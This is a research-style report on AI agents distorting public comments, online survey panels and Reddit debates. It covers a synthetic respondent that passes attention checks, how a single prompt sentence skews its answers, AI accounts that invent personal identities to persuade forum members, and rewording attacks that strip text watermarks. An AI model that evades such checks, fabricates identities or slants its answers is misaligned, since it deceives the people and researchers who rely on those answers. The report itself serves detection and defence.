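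### What identity checks would cost

The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal and a system that would require human verification for every comment. Simpler checks are weak. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* includes suggestions from public consultation specialists, such as asking for a ZIP code. Few people would mind giving one, but it shows only where a commenter claims to live, not whether the resident named on a comment sent it.

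Asking each person to confirm their comment would address consent directly, but some genuine commenters would not bother. If the South Coast agency had counted only the emails that the named sender confirmed, it would have kept 2 of the 172 it checked. More people would presumably confirm if asked when they sent the comment, but some would still drop out. Commenting online has made it easier for carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to take part, and extra steps could put some of them off.

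Identity checks also take away some anonymity. Californians can comment at local public meetings without giving their real names, and someone criticising a local employer might have good reason to withhold theirs. One proposal is to verify people's identities and then let them comment anonymously. This would hide their names from the public, but someone would still have to hold the identity data, and a leak could expose the commenters.

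Agencies could avoid part of the problem by paying less attention to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the federal law on rulemaking focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A sound objection to the cost of a heat pump is equally sound whether an agency receives it once or 20,000 times. Elected board members will still want to know how many residents object. A count of emails is a poor measure of that, and a survey of a random sample would be much better, provided that people, not AI agents, answer it.

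## Opinion polls answered by AI agents

Many pollsters and academics now buy answers from online opt-in panels instead of drawing random samples. People sign up for these panels to take surveys for money, and they can have an AI agent answer for them.

In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI agent could pass the checks researchers use to catch careless or automated survey respondents. Nobody appears to have shown that AI agents changed the result of a published election poll. Researchers disagree about how many agents are in survey panels. If agents shifted a poll's results by two points, the pollster might have no way to detect it.

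### How panels recruit, pay and check respondents

*How to stop the survey-taking AI chatbots that threaten to upend social science* (Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) lists Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific among the platforms that researchers use to reach many people quickly and cheaply. Participants often receive a fixed sum based on how long the survey should take, typically at $6 to $12 an hour. They therefore earn more per hour if they rush, and can earn more still if they hand the work to software.

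Some companies run closed panels and vet each member. One of them, Verasight (2026), reports that it verifies people when they join, limits how many surveys they can take and monitors how they respond. Other companies act as marketplaces and pass on respondents from many suppliers. Pollsters can avoid volunteers by writing to randomly chosen home addresses.

Researchers add their own checks to the questionnaire. An attention check tells respondents to give a particular answer. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, a study of emotions, 509 people had to type only a highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capital letters. The researchers removed the 69 people who failed, describing them as "AI-generated or inattentive" because the check could not show which they were. Logic puzzles catch people who click at random, and consistency checks compare answers that should agree, such as age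 and year of birth. Some surveys also ask about something almost no one has done, such as visiting the moon.

Most of these checks test for carelessness, so an AI agent that answers carefully passes them, just as a careful person does. "Reverse shibboleths" are instead tasks that a language model can do easily but almost no person can, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, so a correct answer indicates that the respondent is a machine.

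### Westwood's synthetic respondent

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that reads a survey page, passes each question to a language model and enters the reply. He mainly used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model now far behind the best. For each run, the program drew a random persona with an age, gender, race, education, income, party and state. With each new question, it sent the model this profile and all the persona's earlier answers. The prompt, about 500 words long, was the same for every survey and did not say how to answer particular questions.

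The profile and the memory kept the answers consistent. Average monthly rent rose from $591 for the poorest personas to $2,154 for the richest. An 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because the children would have grown up. Personas who had not finished high school named 30% of state capitals correctly, and those with postgraduate degrees named 95.5%.

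Westwood gave 20 attention checks to each of 300 personas. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done anything impossible. It also declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths, which are tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, usually by saying it didn't know.

The study also gives two larger totals, 6,700 trials and 43,800 evaluations, which cover all 139 questions across its experiments. In both Westwood's October manuscript and the published abstract, the 99.8% applies only to the 6,000 attention-check trials. District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces the abstract. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", which is too broad, because attention checks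 are only one way to detect a machine.

The agent could also imitate human typing and mouse movements, but Westwood skipped this slower step when generating most of the data. The 99.8% figure therefore covers the agent's answers but not its behaviour on the page, which might have exposed it. He also did not compare the answers with those of a large human sample. Overall, the agent named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood calls unrealistically high for a typical person.

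Having an AI agent complete a survey cost about $0.05, while the typical payment for completing one was $1.50. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions was enough to bias the results. When asked about the 2028 presidential election, 38.3% of personas chose the Republican without an added sentence, 97.3% with a pro-Republican one and 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The personas still reported the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster looking at that question would have seen nothing odd.

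Agents can distort academic experiments without being told to. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans would rather attack a non-democracy than a democracy. In an earlier replication with people, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy. Among the personas played by his agent, the figures were 57% and 23%. The agent had usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers exaggerated the effect the researchers were looking for, so they would have little reason to question the result.

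### How few answers flip a poll

If a poll of 1,500 people puts candidate A 2 percentage points ahead of candidate B, A has 30 more supporters in the sample, so 31 added responses for B reverse the lead. In general, B takes the lead once the number of added responses for B exceeds the original sample size multiplied by A's percentage lead.

| A's lead in a poll of 1,500 | Added responses that put B ahead | Their share of the enlarged sample |
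|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 1.1% |
| 2 points | 31 | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 76 | 4.8% |
| 10 points | 151 | 9.1% |

Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 added responses would have changed which candidate led. These numbers are small because the race was close, with leads of roughly half a point to three points.

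He also calculated that 55 to 97 responses would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. He seems to have used the margin for one candidate's share, which is about 2.5 points in a poll of this size. The margin for the lead is about twice that, so an attacker would need roughly 90 to 140 responses to exceed it.

The calculation starts with the fake responses already in the sample, but getting them there is harder. If a panel has 100,000 genuine members and invites people at random, an attacker would need about 2,070 fake members to expect 31 fakes alongside 1,500 real respondents. Panels that let anyone join and take a survey at once are much easier targets. Westwood thinks polls that pick addresses at random are probably immune.

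Screening further raises the number of fakes needed. If checks remove 90% of them, 310 have to enter for 31 to remain. Pollsters can also reduce the effect of fakes by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. If they weight by party, a block of fakes who all claim to be Republicans will count for less. Weighting protects less against an agent like Westwood's, which kept its personas' party labels and changed only their opinions.

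Averaging several polls dilutes the effect of a corrupted one. Thirty fake respondents in a sample of 1,500 move a poll's lead by about two points, but if only one poll in ten is affected, the average lead moves by 0.2 points. Westwood simulated an attack on five polls out of ten, with fewer than 30 fake respondents in each, and found that it could turn a narrow average lead into a statistical tie. An attacker would have to get fake respondents into several companies' panels to do this.

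A false lead in a poll might affect donations, news coverage or turnout, but Westwood did not test whether it changes any votes.

### The survey companies' reply

Survey companies reply that an agent has to get past the company's own checks as well as those in the questionnaire. Gordon, who works for Prolific, says in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that a well-run platform can examine the device, how someone physically uses it, the browser and the network connection. It can also compare each account's behaviour over months.

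Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that completing one survey from a link is much easier than lasting in a panel without human help. PNAS, which published Westwood's study, rejected their letter. Gordon co-wrote the letter, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. Their distinction is still sound, and Westwood did not test whether his agent could last in a panel.

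Prolific tested its own detector on five AI agents, each of which completed a survey 25 times, and on about 125 people. The detector classified all of them correctly. CloudResearch, another survey company, reported that it detected every agent and correctly identified more than 99% of people. Even with no errors in 125 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the test measured how well the detector catches those five agents, and someone trying to get into a panel might build a different one.

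Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Introducing authenticity checks* advertises the detector with a "100% Human Guarantee", under which customers get back twice what they paid for any participant the detector flags. The guarantee does not cover agents that the detector misses.

In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood says nobody can verify Prolific's claims because the company has not given outside researchers access to the detector. Gordon and his co-authors make a similar complaint about Westwood's code. Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into a live survey, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check his pass rates, but they can't run his complete agent against a company's defences. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run that test himself.

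### How many agents are in live panels

The most informative measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on AI agents that they ran themselves, so they knew which respondents were human. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and hardly any people. More than 16% of the people failed some of the rejected tests, and without the in-person group, the researchers could have mistaken such people for agents.

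Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Zhang and colleagues then surveyed 893 respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed at least one test was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41.0% on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

These are the shares of respondents flagged, which may include some people and miss some agents. If the tests catch a fraction t of agents and wrongly flag a fraction f of people, the share of agents is (flagged − f) / (t − f). With t = 100% and f = 2.4%, the estimate is about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. But the people tested in person had little chance to look things up or paste text, as people at home can. If 6% of genuine Prolific members would fail for such reasons, the estimate for Prolific falls to zero. If the tests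 catch only half of the agents, with f still at 2.4%, it rises to nearly 8%.

Zhang and colleagues examined how often such tests might miss AI agents. The tests caught all six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey. They also caught commercial agents running a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt without human help, which suggests that he went too far in calling most current detection methods obsolete. When a person helped the agent, the tests missed up to a third of runs. They never caught a further agent whose builder knew the tests and could practise on them.

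That last agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents this good are unlikely to be common, because nobody could make money with them. This reasoning applies to people who want the payment, but someone who wants to change a poll can afford to lose money. At that price, 31 responses would cost about $193, plus the cost of getting the accounts. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) expect the cost to fall and warn that every published set of tests shows operators which behaviour to suppress.

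*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Gordon and funded by Prolific, found far fewer agents among 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. It used the pilot test of Prolific's own detector as its ground truth. Most of the flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models.

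The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Prolific's detector checks for signs of automation in the browser and the session, while Zhang and colleagues' tests also flag some people who paste in text. Both find that MTurk is much worse than the other platforms. Verasight cites two independent studies as finding "near zero evidence" of agents among its respondents, but its rate of 8.6% is not near zero and is significantly higher than the rate for people tested in person.

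People who answer with a chatbot's help are a separate problem, and probably a more common one. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using a chatbot. Chatbot help damages research that relies on written answers more than polls, where respondents can pick a candidate without assistance.

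Checking the written answers is a weak way to find AI agents. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested text detectors on genuine responses and on AI responses they had generated themselves. The detectors easily caught simple uses of a chatbot but did little better than chance against agents with personas. Combining clues from a respondent's behaviour across the whole survey worked better.

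### Why a corrupted poll may never come to light

A crude attack is easy to notice. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that was expected to draw about 60 responses and had received 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Thirty-one extra responses to a poll of 1,500 would not stand out this way.

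The poll's result would not stand out either. The lead in a poll of 1,500 people has a standard error of about 2.6 points from chance alone, so a two-point shift is smaller than the typical difference between two uncorrupted polls taken on the same day. Even if the polls were otherwise identical, it would take about 13 corrupted polls and 13 uncorrupted ones for a two-point gap between their averages to be statistically significant. Real polls also differ in wording, weighting and recruitment, and any of these could explain the gap.

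Pollsters usually have no true figure to check a result against. An election provides one for a campaign's final polls, but even then a two-point miss is normal, and voters may have changed their minds. Most poll questions, such as which country is America's main military rival, are never put to a vote. When Westwood told his agent never to answer that question in a way that reflected badly on China, the share of personas naming China fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. A few dozen such answers in a real survey would shift the result slightly, and no later event would correct it.

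Agents can bias a poll even if their owners only want the payment for completing it. Westwood's personas favoured the Democratic candidate for 2028 by 56.3% to 38.3% without being told to. If agents like these made up 4% of the sample in an evenly divided country, they would give the Democrat a false lead of about 0.7 points.

Agents may resemble each other more than people do, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest watching for answers that become too similar across a sample. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) found that AI stand-ins for survey respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Such distortions could expose a sample that was half AI, but if agents were only 2% of the sample, the other 98% of answers would hide them.

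Stricter screening can make a poll less accurate. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared trap questions, CloudResearch's commercial screening system, and matching names to a list of registered voters as ways to screen 11,114 people whom Pew had surveyed in November 2024. Pew did not know for certain which respondents were bogus, so Mercer judged the methods by signs of quality, such as whether people agreed with everything. Removing bogus respondents generally helped, but no method worked reliably. Matching to the voter list increased error because it threw out genuine people.

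Checking identities when people join would make fake accounts more expensive, but a verified person can still hand the survey to an AI agent. Video or biometric checks could address this problem, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers and political minorities would be among the most likely to refuse them, which would bias the sample in another way.

The panel company can see accounts and devices, and the pollster can see individual answers, but readers usually see only percentages, which reveal little about fraud. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a recent fraud in which a firm called Wedgewood Polls released polls from June 2026 through the autumn. The New York Times and other major poll aggregators included its numbers.

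The pollster Wedgewood had invented most of its data. It confessed on 20 October, after the aggregator FiftyPlusOne examined raw data from the firm and asked for comment. FiftyPlusOne had vetted the firm earlier and confirmed that one of the people behind it had worked in polling (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*). If a few dozen AI agents had answered a genuine poll instead, the pollster would have had nothing to confess, and almost all of the raw data would have been real.

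## AI commenters on a Reddit debate forum, and the limits of recognising AI text

An AI agent answering a poll mostly ticks boxes, but on a debate forum it has to write arguments for people who read them closely and reply. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written comments could change minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. They did not tell members about the experiment or that AI was writing the comments.

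Forum members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*. They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the researchers gave the language model only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For a "community aligned" reply, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

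For each post, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked the best one. The researchers say one of their team checked every comment for harmful content. All three models are now far behind the best.

Many of the accounts invented a life story. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The Decoder also lists a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label a public archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. The account claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of these comments.

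### How it came to light

The researchers themselves disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, as part of their approved study plan. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told members in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces.

Critics mainly objected that nobody had consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The moderators also accused the researchers of switching to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee, which had authorised "values based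 arguments".

According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on members. That method can test how convincing an argument is, but it can't test whether people on a live forum notice that AI wrote it. The researchers could still have asked the moderators for permission, though the moderators say they would have refused.

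The ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal. It had no power to block publication. Within days of the moderators' announcement, Reddit was preparing legal demands and the researchers had decided not to publish.

### Did nobody notice?

The researchers reported in their draft that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. The researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

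The forum's rules make this silence much less informative. When the moderators announced the experiment, they told members that Rule 3 did not prevent them from discussing the fake AI accounts in that thread. This implies that the rule normally barred members from publicly accusing each other of being an AI. A suspicious member who obeyed it would have reported the comment privately or moved on, and the researchers could not see private reports. The moderators mention no such reports in their announcement, which is weak evidence that there were few.

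Reddit had also removed many of the accounts. The list that the researchers gave the moderators when disclosing the study included accounts Reddit had already taken down for breaking its terms of service. Only 13 of the 34 accounts were still active when the moderators made their announcement, and the moderators had not yet asked Reddit to remove any. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, find the order of events confusing, but it seems clear that Reddit caught at least some accounts without the moderators' help.

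Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts". He did not say whether software or staff had found them, or on what evidence. The evidence may have been a technical trace, such as a shared connection, rather than anything in the comments.

The researchers knew which accounts were theirs, so this is a rare case in which detection can be measured. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), though some may have posted for weeks first. Lee also said Reddit had not known about the experiment, so the company had recognised many of the accounts as fake without discovering the scheme behind them.

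The experiment was "undetected" only in the sense that, as far as is known, no member publicly accused an account of being an AI and nobody outside the team uncovered the study.

### How much the persuasion figures show

The draft compares the share of AI comments that earned a delta with the share for human members.

| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
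|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised AI had a higher rate than 99% of members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. But the generic AI's rate was almost the same, so the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people helped.

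These figures come from a short draft that was never peer reviewed, and the selection of posts could have inflated them. The researchers excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They commented on 1,061 posts, then dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If stubborn posters were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would be unusually easy to persuade. The researchers do not say in the draft whether they applied the same exclusions to the human comments.

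The deletions alone probably don't explain the whole gap. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned around 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. Even if they earned none on the deleted posts, their rate over all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. An AI judge chose each AI comment as the best of 16 attempts, while the human average includes hasty remarks. The AI accounts could invent a relevant personal experience whenever it helped, which an honest member cannot do. Alpert and Adams add that some of the people who awarded deltas may themselves have been bots. A delta is only a public gesture made at the time, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

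### The best possible detector for a single text

Whether anyone could have recognised the comments from their wording is partly a mathematical question. Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on this score that holds for every detector, however clever. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between AI text and human text. If P(x) is the probability that a person writes text x, and Q(x) is the probability that the AI does, then

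TV = ½ × the sum over all texts of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

TV is 0 if people and the AI produce every text with the same probability. It is 1 if no text that the AI might write could have come from a person. The limit is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

To see why, suppose a detector catches a share t of AI texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. The difference t − f cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest possible gap between the two sources' chances of producing a text from any given set. So t is at most f + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. The formula is the area under the line that plots this maximum t against f, from f = 0 to f = 1.

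With TV = 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. With TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even at this level, a platform that can flag no more than 1% of real people's comments would miss about half of the AI ones.

| TV | Best possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch while flagging 1% of human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
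| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Nobody knows the total variation distance between human and AI comments on a real forum, because there are far too many possible texts to measure their probabilities. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this distance will shrink as models improve. Their evidence comes from artificial data and from GPT-2, a family of models released in 2019, in which the larger models produced text closer to human writing.

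A more capable model won't necessarily write more like a forum member, because companies train chatbots to be helpful and polished, and many people online don't write that way. An operator can train a model to imitate a community, but this may make it less persuasive. The Zurich team's community-aligned model earned about half as many deltas per comment as the other two types. This is only one comparison, and the difference may have other causes.

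### Why a whole account reveals more

The limit applies to all the text the detector is given, which can be more than one comment. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that someone who suspects a social media account can usually read many of its posts. If the posts are independent and the two kinds of writing differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between n AI posts and n human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so a detector can tell them apart given enough posts. The number needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single posts, so halving that distance requires about four times as many posts.

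Suppose that 55% of AI comments and 45% of human comments cite a source, and that the comments are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) for one comment is then 0.1. If an account is equally likely to be an AI or a person, a detector can answer "AI" when more than half of the account's comments cite a source.

| Comments examined | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
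| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 2% |

The archived Zurich accounts posted an average of about 46 comments each, which would give an error rate of about 25% in this example. Pooling all 1,532 comments would reduce the error rate to below 0.01%, but only someone who already knew that the 33 accounts belonged together could do this. The next section covers how to find such links between accounts.

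The real comments had stronger patterns than this. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% expressed disagreement, 75% cited an outside source and 65% appealed to personal experience. Almost all made some claim to authority, whereas earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments made none. The comments were also similar in length, with half between 200 and 256 words. None of these traits is suspicious in a single comment, particularly on a forum where direct replies have to challenge the poster.

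Suppose that an average member claims authority in half of their comments and an AI account does so in 95%. In a sample of ten comments, the member would have about a 1% chance of claiming authority in at least nine, and the AI account about a 91% chance, so ten comments would seem to be enough to tell them apart.

But not all real members write like the average member. A lawyer who cites a case in every comment would fail this test every time, and reading more of her comments would only make the detector more confident in its mistake. Longer histories correct for chance variation but not for a wrong assumption about how a particular person writes. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the same difficulty, noting that human writing has no single standard because schoolchildren, novelists and scientists working in a second language all write differently.

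Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection is still possible in principle but needs more text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores had followed normal distributions, a second independent passage would have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else, such as training the classifier on pairs, may have contributed to the jump. Comments from one account are also rarely independent, because they share topics and habits.

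### How well software and people do

Real detectors fall short of the theoretical limit, and short comments are hard for them to classify. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines 223,775 Reddit comments using two detectors. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognise comments from only one language model, GPT-4o, by then more than two years old. A low count from such a detector could mean either that few comments are AI-written or that commenters are using other models.

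Detection software also mistakes human writing for AI text. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose familiar words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%.

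Those detectors are old, and the result does not hold for every detector. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from an American graduate admissions test, and these separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly without disadvantaging non-native speakers. According to Schnell, a detector can work very well on the kind of writing its makers developed it for and badly on other kinds. Forum comments vary far more than exam essays.

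A result such as "98% AI-generated" is also easy to misread. It may be the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even a true probability would depend on how common the detector's makers assumed AI text to be.

People do not reliably recognise AI text. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, asked more than 1,000 people to tell bot posts from human ones in discussion threads, and the participants did poorly. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), judges of AI-generated Reddit discussions cited politeness, too much agreement, a lack of swearing and a shortage of personal stories as reasons for suspicion.

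Several of those clues would have failed on r/changemyview, where the AI accounts disagreed in nearly every comment and told personal stories freely. The judges were describing how a chatbot tends to write by default, whereas the Zurich team selected comments for their persuasiveness.

Without a rule against accusing each other of using AI, members might have exposed some of the accounts, but they would also have hurt real people, such as those who happen to write formally. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026), a study of 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, found that accusations of AI use had shifted from detection towards social gatekeeping, and that linguistic features did not reliably distinguish AI writing from human writing.

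### What watermarks and provenance labels can do

A watermark avoids the mathematical limit by making AI text different from human text. In one well-known method, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model writes each word, and the model favours green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program that has the rule can count the green words.

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step. A person writing a 200-word comment would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A model that used 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test on news articles in which this method detected 99.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones.

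Rewording AI text can remove its watermark. When Sadasivan and colleagues had other AI models repeatedly reword watermarked passages, the share the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also showed that an outsider could learn enough about the hidden pattern to write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the AI. A watermark is therefore not conclusive proof that a person used AI, because someone could have forged it to frame them.

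Watermarking also works only if every major model has it, because an operator can choose a model without it. The Zurich team used models from three companies, including the open-weight Llama 3.1. Watermarks on the other two companies' models would not have exposed the comments generated with Llama.

Provenance labels are records attached to a file that show which tool made it and how it has been edited. They can help establish where a photograph or video came from, if the platform keeps them. They are of little use for comments, because copying text into a comment box leaves the file and its label behind. A missing label doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a comment, since almost no human comment has one.

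An AI company could also store everything its models write and search those records for a suspicious comment. This needs no hidden pattern, but Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated rewording cut the search's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. Storing users' conversations raises serious privacy concerns, and the search covers only that company's models.

r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI text, so a genuine watermark would be good evidence that a comment there had broken the rules. It would not show deception on a forum that allows AI help, just as it would not show that a public comment was forged.

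## Coordinated accounts: Romania's annulled election and the warning about AI swarms

A long comment history can help expose a single AI account, but to expose a network of fake accounts, investigators have to work out which accounts belong together. They usually look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. In December 2024, Romania annulled a presidential election after its intelligence services described a coordinated online campaign supporting the first-round winner. Two years later, the campaign's best-known funder is facing trial, but nobody has publicly established who directed the whole campaign, how much AI it used or how many votes it changed.

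### How coordination detection works

An investigator picks a feature that accounts might share, such as posting times, wording, links or the people they reply to. A program counts the matches between every pair of accounts and connects the pairs that match more often than chance would explain. Accounts that work together then appear as a dense cluster in the network.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each post in 10 of the day's 1,000 waking minutes, chosen at random. Any two accounts will post in the same minute an average of 0.1 times a day (10 × 10 / 1,000), or 3 times in 30 days. The probability that a given pair does so at least 20 times in 30 days is about 8 in 100 billion. The accounts form 499,500 pairs, but the probability that at least one pair reaches 20 by chance is still only about 1 in 24,000.

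A lower threshold of 8 matches would produce about 5,900 false links across all the pairs, because any given pair has about a 1.2% chance of matching at least that many times.

Genuine users can exceed even the strict threshold. Suppose the same 1,000 people watch a nightly political programme and post their 10 daily comments during the same 100 minutes. Two strangers would then match an average of 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 time a day, or 30 times a month, which is more than the 20 that seemed impossible. The tiny probability was correct only for people posting at random times. Investigators can compare each pair with other accounts that follow the same events, but they have to judge which accounts make a fair comparison.

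Busy accounts also match often just because they post a lot. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), a study of the messaging service Telegram, corrects for this by dividing the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post counts. Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches between them score 0.05, while two campaign channels with 100 posts each and 40 matches score 0.4. Without the correction, large news channels ranked above the planted campaigns the researchers were trying to find.

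Even a real link between accounts doesn't prove deception. Party volunteers, trade unions and pop stars' fans all coordinate, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Investigators also need evidence of something hidden, such as a false identity or an undisclosed sponsor.

### The first round and the annulment

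Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with no party, skipped the major television debates and had been polling in single digits. On 24 November 2024 he won the first round with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court let the result stand on 2 December, and officials began preparing for a second round on 8 December.

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes alleging manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Complaints reached the Constitutional Court the next day. On 6 December the Court unanimously annulled the entire election and ordered a new one (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024).

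The Court therefore had about two days with the public version of the intelligence. According to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026), the presidency now accepts that the evidence was incomplete because there was too little time to check it thoroughly, but maintains that later checks confirmed it. It was responding to a critical report by the nationalist party AUR.

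The presidency lists three grounds for the annulment. Opaque use of digital technology, including social media algorithms, gave one candidate much more exposure. Election advertising without the legally required labels did the same. The candidate also declared that he had spent nothing, despite a highly visible campaign. The unlabeled advertising and the spending declaration could be violations even if every account that promoted Georgescu belonged to a real Romanian acting openly.

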